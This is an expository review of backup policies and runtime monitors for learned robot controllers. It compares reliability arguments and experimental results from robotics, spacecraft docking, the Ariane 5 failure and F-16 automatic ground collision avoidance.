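A critic may give a low risk estimate only because it was not trained on anything similar. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), the recovery policy therefore also takes over when the critic has too little evidence for its estimate, not only when the estimated risk is too high.

For each proposed action, the critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The estimated risk is m, and the other three give the uncertainty due to a lack of data, β/(ν(α − 1)). The number ν roughly measures how much evidence supports the estimate. With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.05 when ν is 10. The limit in the physical robot test was 0.45, so only the first case would trigger a takeover. As a check, the researchers trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the same kind of failure, and the uncertainty fell as the data increased.

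Eysenbach and colleagues measured uncertainty by training many networks, while SEVI needs only one calculation per action. On the physical robot, that calculation took 2.6 ms, compared with 8.2 ms for a group of five critics. Either would have been fast enough for this robot, which chose a new action every 100 ms, but the difference could matter for one that acts more often.

Shithil and Liu trained their recovery policy on demonstrations in which people guided the robot by remote control out of situations close to failure. They used 200 demonstrations on the physical robot and 150 for each simulated task. They avoided trial and error because the policy would have had to experiment where mistakes cause damage. Training rewarded the policy for reducing the estimated risk and for staying close to what the people did. The recovery policy didn't change while the task policy learned.

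In the two simulated tasks, a robot had to remove the middle block from a stack or carry a nut to a peg. In the physical task, a robot arm had to plug in a USB connector without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training, followed by the success rate of the final policy.

| Setup | Removing a block | Carrying a nut | USB connector |
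|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 270, 67% | 450, 52% | 56, 71% |
| Standard safety critic | 220, 75% | 358, 61% | 35, 68% |
| SEVI, risk trigger only | 234, 77% | 360, 63% | 32, 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty triggers | 154, 81% | 310, 67% | 15, 83% |

The last three setups used the same recovery policy, so differences in their results come from the monitor. With only the risk trigger, SEVI's critic did about as well as the standard one. Adding the uncertainty trigger roughly halved the unsafe events in the USB task, and the robot also learned the task better. Across the three tasks, using both triggers led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using the uncertainty trigger alone.

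The simulated results come from five seeds, and the physical results come from three sessions per setup, each three hours long. The number of unsafe events in the USB task varied by only about four between sessions, so the drop from 32 to 15 is probably not due to luck. But all the sessions used the same arm and the same task, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work with other arms or tasks. Even with both triggers, the robot had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes of training.

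Shithil and Liu also tested the critics separately after adding unfamiliar objects and rearranging the cables. SEVI's critic identified 57% of the unsafe attempts and correctly passed 91% of the safe ones, compared with 54% and 64% without the uncertainty trigger. The higher pass rate for safe attempts is puzzling, because a second trigger can add alarms but can't remove any. The two versions probably also used different risk thresholds, so the uncertainty estimate may not explain all of the reduction in false alarms. SEVI's critic still missed 43% of the unsafe attempts in these unfamiliar conditions, where an uncertainty trigger should be most useful.

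## Whether the backup deserves more trust than the policy it backs up

The main reason to trust a backup policy more than the task policy is that the backup has a narrower job. A narrower job takes less code, as in Sha's pairing of a complex controller with a simple one, so engineers can inspect more of the code or prove more of it correct. Success is also easy to judge, and testers can start a trial in the middle of an emergency instead of waiting for one to happen.

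Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no faults.

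The main reason to distrust a backup is that it acts only in difficult states. Suppose it would fail from one in 1,000 of the states a vehicle passes through, and all of these are among the 2% of states in which the backup takes over. It would then fail in one of every 20 takeovers, even though it would succeed from 99.9% of all states.

A backup also gets little use. If it takes over for three seconds once a month, it runs for 36 seconds a year, so a leaking brake line or an outdated setting can go unnoticed for a long time. It may also share sensors, models, training data or code with the task policy. If the task policy and the monitor both use one camera to measure distance, a dirty lens can send the vehicle towards a wall and also keep the monitor from raising an alarm.

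### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Suppose the task policy fails to stop for one obstacle in 1,000, and the backup fails at the same rate in tests. If the failures are independent, both policies fail on one obstacle in a million. But suppose 1% of obstacles are hard to detect, and each policy fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each still fails on one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on the hard obstacles are independent, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all obstacles, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the first estimate.

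Channels A and B fail on a given kind of demand (an occasion when the system has to act) with probabilities θ_A and θ_B. In general, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen demand is the product of their overall failure probabilities plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. Engineers can rarely measure this covariance.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid it by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is not perfect.

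A joint failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect, because a perfect B would have acted. The proof assumes the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Imperfection is a fixed property of B's design, the same on every demand. Once p_A and p_B are known, it therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the probabilities multiply:

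P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one joint failure in 100,000 demands. This is an average over possible designs. If equally careful teams built 100 such systems, we would expect the simple channel to be perfect in 99 of them, so those systems would never have a joint failure. The remaining system may have one as often as once in 1,000 demands.

The bound requires that either channel can make the system safe alone and that the two share very little machinery. For a task policy and its backup, "channel B" must therefore include the monitor, because the backup can't make the system safe if nothing triggers it. The analysis also leaves out hardware breakdowns and assumes that the safety properties are the right ones.

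The argument for trusting the backup also assumes that it never turns a success into a failure. An unnecessary shutdown at a power station mostly costs money, but a vehicle that brakes for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such failures separately, citing American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. As its designers had specified, a monitor on that aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the cockpit displays for a while. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast, so the pilots lost their displays when they most needed them.

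Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes, and assume that the system always fails if one is present:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

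They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which brings the example's total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, improving either channel barely lowers the total unless engineers can also rule out common causes.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* develops an alternative that avoids C by working with levels of confidence. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the joint probability is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves up to 15% doubt, which is a lot for a safety-critical system. Littlewood and Rushby also acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had experience in assigning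 probabilities of imperfection, so the figure of 10⁻² is only an illustration.

### Failures that separate channels share

One way to avoid shared faults is to have separate teams write each program. In N-version programming, several such programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently by running a million tests on each of 27 versions written from the same specification.

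In Knight and Leveson's experiment on N-version programming, programs often failed on the same inputs. In a conclusion quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, they rejected the model of independent failures at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment concerned only the independence of failures and did not show that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby read the results as evidence that the average benefit can be considerable. However, an engineer can't calculate the benefit for one system by multiplying failure rates.

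For the most critical systems, testing can't show that the backup and the main policy fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the failure rates these systems require are too low for experiments to establish independence. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

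*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in multiple versions has revived because language models write programs cheaply. This removes the old objection about cost, but it doesn't make the versions' failures independent. Versions from a single model could share errors from its training data as well as from the specification.

A backup that runs the same software as the active unit gives no protection against a fault in that software. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, had two units for measuring its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. According to the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996), both units failed simultaneously. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at about 3,700 m.

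The fault was in an alignment calculation that had no use after lift-off but was still running. It produced a number too large for the format in which the software tried to store it, and each unit shut down in response. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) quotes the Board's conclusion that the loss of guidance was due to specification and design errors in the software. A standby with the same hardware and software protects against a random fault, such as a broken component in one unit, but not against a design error that the same flight conditions trigger in both.

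The software had come almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where horizontal speed built up slowly enough to keep the number within range. Sha's confidence in the Boeing 777's secondary controller also rests on long service in an older machine. Such a record is evidence only for the conditions the older machine operated in. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore calls for tests of the complete system with realistic flight data. It also recommends that sensors keep sending their best available data, because shutting a unit down helps only if its replacement is healthy.

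### One recovery policy with different task policies

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured how often a learned backup fails on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. For each, they trained a recovery policy to steady the robot from random poses, then froze that policy while a task policy learned to walk or run. A monitor measured how far the body's height and tilt were from a normal standing pose, and the recovery policy took over when this distance passed a limit that increased during training.

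The table compares SafeExplorer with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, used without a backup. The fall counts are averages over ten seeds, except for falls while training the recovery policy, which the researchers trained once per robot.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO alone | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
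| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Falls while training the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction if these also count | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Takeovers that ended in a fall | 0.2% | 8.7% | at most 3.0% |

The large reductions assume that a recovery policy already exists. On Ant, training one caused about 20 times as many falls as SafeExplorer later had. Those falls may be acceptable if they happen in simulation or in a protective rig, or if many training runs share the recovery policy. If 40 runs share it, the reductions are 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold.

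Adding a recovery policy can also lead to more falls. Daneshmand and colleagues tried two other training methods on Ant with the same monitor rule and the same recovery policy. Runs with these methods averaged about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than runs with no backup. One of the methods used Recovery RL's relabelling rule but not its safety critic, so the result is little evidence about Recovery RL as a whole.

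One of SafeExplorer's additions is an imitation rule under which the task policy learns to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from takeovers that brought the robot back inside the limit. To test this rule, the researchers recorded every state in which the recovery policy had taken over, then ran the recovery policy again from each one. On Ant, it avoided a fall in 91.3% of these replays (the table lists the other 8.7%), compared with 70.4% when the task policy had trained without the rule. The task policy trained with the rule also needed fewer takeovers, 16,366 instead of 35,150. These figures imply about 1,400 failed recoveries with the rule and 10,400 without it.

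The recovery policy was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the states in which it took over. Engineers therefore cannot measure a backup's success rate once and apply it to every task policy. The size of the difference is less certain, because the test used only one training run per version. On HalfCheetah and Go1, where the recovery policy was more reliable, the rule barely changed the survival rate.

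In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the Ant recovery policy is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and having a backup does not lower the bound. Their argument suits a simple braking circuit far better than a neural network that has already failed in tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that it is practically equivalent to perfection. A policy that fails in 8.7% of takeovers doesn't meet that standard either, so trusting it requires evidence from the states in which it will have to act.

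### Missed triggers, late triggers and failed recoveries

A system with a backup can fail to prevent harm because the monitor never raises an alarm, because the alarm comes too late, or because the backup fails from a state it should have been able to recover from. If m is the probability of a missed trigger, l the probability that an alarm comes too late, and f the probability that the backup fails after a timely alarm, the total is

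m + (1 − m)(l + (1 − l)f).

Suppose the monitor misses 10 of 1,000 dangers and raises the alarm too late in another 20. Those 30 cases end in accidents even if the backup is flawless. A backup that fails in 1% of the remaining cases adds about 10 more, for a total of about 40.

Daneshmand and colleagues' tests with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, show all three problems. The researchers first measured each recovery policy's catch rate, the share of falls it prevented from 200 states in which the walker would almost certainly have fallen without help. They then trained task policies with different combinations of trigger and recovery policy.

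| Trigger | Catch rate of the recovery policy | Average falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | none | 37,954 |
| Original distance measure, four limits | 97% | 33,003 to 35,477 |
| New measure, about 25% of the way to a fall | 97% | 9,634 |
| New measure, about 45% of the way | 97% | 17,722 |
| New measure, about 85% of the way | 97% | 29,984 |
| New measure, about 25% of the way | 72% | 120,080 |
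| New measure, about 25% of the way | 58% | 115,608 |

(The percentages for the new measure are those at the end of training, because the limit widened during each run.)

With the original measure, the backup was good, but 61% of falls came in episodes where it was never triggered. When the walker's body sank towards the ground, the measured distance rose only to about 0.55, and by then the limit had grown past that value.

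To trust a monitor not to miss dangers, engineers need records of violations that no alarm preceded, including ones from staged faults and unfamiliar conditions. Familiar test cases aren't enough, since SEVI's critic missed 43% of unsafe attempts after the researchers changed the scene. Engineers also need to check what the monitor shares with the task policy. For a simple monitor that watches a complex channel, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of undetected failures by M + f_A × p_B, where f_A is the complex channel's failure rate, p_B is now the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures in shared parts such as sensors. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 hours and p_B is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A shared sensor that fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours would add 100 times as much.

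An alarm can also be blocked after the monitor raises it. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran short of fuel in the tanks that fed its engines, although other tanks held plenty. Both fuel-control computers had known faults, and the active one could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit generates a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer discarded it unless both fuel-control computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Only a test of the whole path from sensor to takeover would reveal this kind of fault.

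In the three middle rows of the Walker2d table, from 25% to 85%, the recovery policy stayed the same but was triggered later, and falls tripled as the limit moved closer to the point of falling. To rule out late triggers, engineers need to prove or measure how much time the backup needs, allowing for sensing delays and worn brakes. After a failure, they can replay the event with a slightly earlier takeover. If the vehicle hits the wall when braking starts 8 m away but stops in time when it starts 12 m away, the trigger was late. If it also hits the wall from 12 m, although working brakes need only 10 m, the fault is in the backup. Recovery RL combined these two cases in its count of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control.

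When the recovery policy's catch rate was 72% or 58%, the walker fell about three times as often as it did without a backup, and the task policy learned almost nothing. Measuring the catch rate before training would have ruled out both recovery policies. But 200 trials can only identify poor candidates. Even 200 successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider statistical testing feasible down to roughly that last rate, if test cases are as likely as they are in real operation and testers can reliably tell success from failure.

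Black-Box Simplex doesn't need a record of trials for its backup, because its monitor checks every plan in simulation. When trust in the backup does come from trials, engineers have to repeat them whenever the task policy changes substantially, because the backup may then have to take over in harder states, as the replays on Ant showed. A proof that covers the whole recoverable set still holds after such a change.

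## Experiments on the task performance lost to takeovers

A backup policy can reduce performance even if it never takes over, because the task policy has to stay in states from which the backup could recover. In the wall example, with checks every half-second, the backup takes over from a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s when it is 17.35 m from the wall. If the backup can brake at only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², stopping from the worst-case speed of 11 m/s takes 24.2 m instead of 12.1 m, so the backup takes over at 5.25 + 24.2 = 29.45 m. If the task policy needs to turn into a side road 20 m before the wall, the vehicle may arrive there at 10 m/s with the strong backup, but must have slowed to 7.9 m/s with the weak one.

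While the backup has control, the task usually makes slow progress or none, and some of that time is lost to nuisance takeovers. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in 10,000 checks causes 3.6 nuisance takeovers an hour. The vehicle loses about 5 s per hour if the backup keeps control for 1.5 s each time, or about 45 s if it keeps control for 12.45 s. Two of the experiments below use these periods. To cause only one nuisance takeover in 1,000 hours, the monitor could make no more than one false alarm in 36 million checks. These figures assume that each false alarm causes a separate takeover, but a reflection that disrupts a sensor for two seconds might cause 20 false alarms in a row and only one takeover.

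Repeated switching adds wear and makes motion jerky, and it sometimes keeps the system from ever finishing its task, as in Kim and colleagues' hallway simulation. The robot in that simulation stayed safe throughout, so counting safety violations would not have revealed the problem.

### A delivery robot at its backup's speed

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the delivery robot, with one backup instead of two and the same 1 m limit. Its task policy was trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of conventional controllers. Its backup steered towards a point 1 m ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 m/s. The researchers ran 480 simulations, 30 for each of eight controllers on each of two tracks, one curved and one 70 m long with square corners. The table shows four of the controllers.

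| Controller | Curved track: average speed | Curved track: largest deviation | Square track: average speed | Square track: largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0.544 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.730 m/s | 1.38 m |
| Backup alone | 0.498 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.490 m/s | 0.54 m |
| Task policy and backup (Simplex) | 0.543 m/s | 0.19 m | 0.492 m/s | 0.71 m |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.995 m/s | 0.34 m | 0.949 m/s | 0.73 m |

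On the curved track, the task policy rarely if ever needed the backup, and Simplex barely reduced task performance. On the square track, the task policy broke the 1 m limit at the corners. Simplex prevented this but removed nearly all of the task policy's speed advantage, leaving the robot 0.002 m/s faster than under the backup alone.

Jäger and colleagues give two reasons. The backup kept control for 12.45 s after each takeover, the longest time it had needed to settle in any of the simulated recoveries that the monitor relied on. The straight sections were also only 7.5 m and 10 m long. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6.2 m in 12.45 s, so a takeover at one corner could last most of the way to the next.

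The other reason is that the certified region was too small. To count as a recovery, a simulated run had to bring the robot within 0.1 m of the path and keep it there for 1.5 s. A run in which the robot was still weaving failed this test, even if the swings were shrinking. As a result, the monitor accepted only states from which the backup would stay within about 0.63 m of the path, although 1 m was permitted. In other places the region was not cautious enough. A second task policy, whose training the researchers had deliberately cut short, still reached 0.94 m from the path under Simplex, because the sharp corners created situations that the offline simulations had not covered.

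Regulated pure pursuit, a conventional controller that slows down for bends and obstacles, stayed within the limit at almost twice the speed of Simplex. The task therefore did not require a learned policy with a backup, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance in such cases. The result also suggests that a backup from the same family of controllers could safely have driven faster than 0.5 m/s.

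### Race cars with an uncertain model

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used one-tenth-scale race cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Twenty times a second, a monitor computed every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. If any of these positions overlapped a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the backup controller took over. It steered towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped completely if an obstacle came within 0.5 m. The task controller regained control after proposing 30 safe commands in a row, which took 1.5 s.

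The researchers simulated three task controllers at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles and with different numbers of cars. They did five one-minute runs of each combination, for a total of 60 runs per controller with Simplex and 60 without it. The totals below are calculated from their collision percentages.

| Task controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
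|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex made the gap-following controller worse. All ten collisions happened at 0.5 m/s in the lighter of the two traffic settings, where this controller had no collisions on its own. This may be because the other cars also drove at 0.5 m/s, so each takeover put a slower car in their way. Takeovers could also do little to help, since the backup was a slower version of the same controller.

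The gap follower also seems to have become stuck near the boundary. At 1.5 m/s, the monitor rated 62–72% of the gap follower's actions as safe when it drove alone, but only 13–17% when the backup could take over. A car moving through a narrow stretch at 0.3 m/s stays there longer, where a command to drive at 1.5 m/s is likely to fail the monitor's test again.

In over 6,000 further one-minute runs, Musau and colleagues varied how much error the monitor allowed for in its model's parameters. When the car's exact position was known, the neural network was in control about 80% of the time with an allowance of either 0% or 10%, 63% of the time at 20%, and 38% at 45%. When the monitor also had to allow for uncertainty about the car's position, the network's share fell from 77% with no allowance for parameter error to 1.6% with an allowance of 45%.

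The experiments measured time in control, not lap times, but the backup's speed limit allows a rough estimate of the lost speed. A car that drives at 1 m/s under its task controller and 0.3 m/s under its backup averages 0.86 m/s if the task controller has control 80% of the time. At 38% it averages 0.57 m/s, and at 1.6% it averages 0.31 m/s. A small amount of uncertainty therefore slowed these cars only a little, but a large amount slowed them almost to the backup's speed.

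Some of the interventions were probably unnecessary, because the monitor assumed that the car would hold one steering command for a second, although the task controller could correct it every 50 ms. In later experiments, looking further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions but greatly increased the use of the backup.

### Smooth correction compared with full takeover

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) compared four filters on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. The speed limit fell as the spacecraft got closer, but the task controller ignored the limit. Two filters switched to a backup controller, and the other two made the smallest correction that would keep the spacecraft within the limits. In each pair, one filter used an explicit formula for the safe states and the other simulated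 the backup controller.

All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. Smooth correction began before the spacecraft reached the limit and kept it slightly below. The switching filter that relied on simulation chattered between the task controller and a backup that steers towards a parking orbit. The other switching filter did not chatter, because its backup applied just enough thrust to hold the spacecraft at the limit. Chattering therefore depends on what the backup does.

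Smooth correction took 3.25 times as long to compute as switching when both used a formula, but only 1.18 times as long when both used simulation. Dunlap and colleagues recommend smooth correction for physical tests and operational use if the computer can handle it, because it interferes less with the task controller. They tested each filter on only one simulated approach and did not measure docking time or fuel use, so little can be concluded from their results about how much the filters reduce task performance.

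The wall example shows why neither method always preserves more task performance. Suppose the monitor checks continuously and the task policy turns into a side road 12 m before the wall. A hard switch at 10 m never intervenes, and the vehicle takes the turn at 10 m/s. Under the earlier smooth rule, braking begins at 20 m, and the vehicle reaches the turn at about 8.8 m/s. Smooth correction is better suited to tasks that stay near the boundary for a long time, such as following a wall, because a hard switch would keep interrupting them. Kim and colleagues' theorems and simulations concern how often a filter leaves the task policy alone, which is different from how much performance is lost, because a slight correction may matter less than a rare but complete takeover.

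Full takeover also has an advantage during training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds per setup. Agents trained with a switching filter based on an explicit formula performed most consistently after the researchers removed it. Agents trained with smooth correction often began succeeding earlier, but their reward improved more slowly. The researchers attribute this to exploration, because a switch that waits until the last moment lets the agent visit more varied states, while smooth correction keeps steering it away from the boundary.

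Training with a penalty for violations but no filter was consistently among the best options. Where a crash in training does no harm, as in a simulator, engineers can therefore train this way and add the backup afterwards, which avoids the loss in task performance altogether.

### Handing control back to a retrained policy

If the backup never returns control, one mistake can stop the task policy from acting for the rest of the mission. If the backup returns control to an unchanged policy, the policy may repeat the mistake at the same place. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) address both problems in *Neural Simplex Architecture* by retraining the task policy while the backup is in control.

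During this time, the task policy runs in "shadow mode", proposing actions that the machine doesn't carry out. A simulator predicts the state each action would have led to one step later. If the backup could not have recovered from that state, the training algorithm gives the action a large penalty. Otherwise, the action earns the usual task reward. The task policy can therefore learn from dangerous actions without executing them.

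One of the two reverse conditions also helps the vehicle that stopped near the wall and never got its task policy back. The monitor simulates the actual task policy for a fixed number of steps, rather than assuming the worst possible actions, and returns control if none of the policy's actions would trigger another takeover. A task policy that would back away from the wall passes this test. If the prediction is wrong, the system has another takeover rather than a crash, since the forward condition still checks every action. The other reverse condition returns control once the system is far enough from the boundary. Phan and colleagues found that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

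The researchers' pendulum experiment compared two ways of training the task policy when it proposed an unrecoverable action. In one, the training algorithm replaced the proposal with the backup's action and learned from that. In the other, it penalised the proposal and ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, the researchers started each policy from the same 1,000 states. The policies trained on the backup's actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, while those trained with the penalty never did. Both learning algorithms they tried gave this result.

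The first kind of policy would therefore have needed the backup every time, because it had learned nothing about the actions it proposed, as in Recovery RL without relabelling. Copying the backup can still work in other designs. SafeExplorer's task policy imitated successful recoveries and so needed fewer takeovers. The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) also favours retraining on the backup's actions, because this needs neither a simulator nor a model of the machine.

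### When a backup raises performance

Defenders of backup policies argue that, to be fair, performance lost to takeovers should be measured against a controller that would be acceptable without a backup, because nobody would be allowed to run the task policy unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point when they say that runtime assurance lets engineers test new controllers on real hardware without compromising safety.

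The delivery robot's relative speed depends heavily on the comparison. On the square track, Simplex was 33% slower than the unprotected task policy, about as fast as the backup alone and 48% slower than regulated pure pursuit. On the curved track, it was 9% faster than the backup alone. The task policy with shortened training most clearly supports the defenders' reply. On its own, it strayed up to 2.88 m from the curved track, too far for use on a pavement. With the backup, it stayed within 0.59 m and averaged 0.589 m/s, 8% faster than the fully trained policy. The backup therefore made a riskier policy usable, but regulated pure pursuit was still faster and so a better choice.

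*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a gain from including a safety override and its penalty in training. Its controllers choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits are better because they require less communication. Removing the override and penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 s to 0.266 s for a pendulum, from 0.308 s to 0.167 s for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 s to 0.222 s for a quadrotor. Because both were removed together, the comparison can't show which of them helped. In another pendulum test, where the waiting time was fixed, the backup acted on 80.6% of steps, so a good score there would reflect the backup more than the task policy.

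Higher success with a backup may also mean that the task policy has come to depend on it. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking setups, agents trained with a backup succeeded in 92% of tests with it active and 34% without it. Penalising agents for takeovers during training raised success without the backup to 46% but lowered success with it to 73%. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the backup. Dependence also varied between random seeds, so a developer would have to test each trained agent with the backup switched off to detect it.

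## Flight tests and service records of automatic takeover in aircraft

In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a backup policy that takes control from the pilot moments before the aircraft would hit the ground. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016, so the evidence about it includes years of ordinary service as well as tests. The task policy is a human pilot, who may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or fixated on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

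Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, explained how the system works in an interview with Air Force Magazine:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map, and the software works out a profile of the highest points ahead.
3. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began at that moment.
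4. If the predicted path would touch the profile, the backup takes over. Just before this, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds.
5. The backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times his normal weight.
6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back.

The monitor simulates the backup policy, as Model Predictive Shielding does. The pilot can disable the system or, during a recovery, pull harder than the system does.

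Earlier systems triggered at a fixed height, but the height needed to recover varies widely with dive angle. At 250 m/s (900 km/h), a 5 g pull-up loses about 24 m from a 10° dive and about 750 m from a 60° dive, not counting the time it takes to roll level and build up to 5 g. A trigger set at 750 m to allow for the steeper dive would interrupt every low-level flight, while one set at 24 m would act too late in a steep dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless kept a preset altitude as its trigger and adopted only the recovery manoeuvres.

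### Why the takeover comes so late

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists three design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means that the system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second means that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.

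Avoiding interference with the pilot ranks above preventing collisions, so the takeover has to wait until the pilot would normally have pulled up, even though an earlier takeover would be safer. To find that point, pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns said that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, which is also the limit in the nuisance criterion that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Her team set the trigger at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time (the time left before a recovery would start too late), which is long enough for the computer to react and recover but too short for a pilot.

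The late trigger leaves little room for error. In a 60° dive at 250 m/s, the aircraft descends about 54 m in 0.25 seconds and 173 m in 0.8 seconds. An error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position could use up much of that height.

Avoiding interference with pilots may still prevent more collisions in the end. The Air Force had already put six manual warning systems on the F-16, but according to Burns, the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

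A pull-up that avoids the ground can cause a mid-air collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory's Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System chooses among nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down and locking the controls until the danger has passed. Engineers then combined it with the ground-avoidance system so that neither would steer an aircraft into the danger the other was meant to prevent. They flight-tested the combination in 2017, but according to the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it still needed a suitable data link between aircraft before it could enter service.

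### Saves, estimates and crashes

Before Auto GCAS entered service, its test programme included 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups. Shapiro reports that none of the pull-ups failed. If they were independent and resembled real emergencies, this result would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 560. But the test pilots approached the ground deliberately, and engineers were watching the equipment closely.

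Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved in service differ. *Auto GCAS*, published by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a higher count than two Air Force Research Laboratory publications, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and an article on the congressional report.

| Source | Date of the count | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Magazine | Within four months of September 2014 | 2 | 2 |
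| Shapiro | May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, article on the congressional report | Latest save in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, page on the system | Undated | 11 | 12 |
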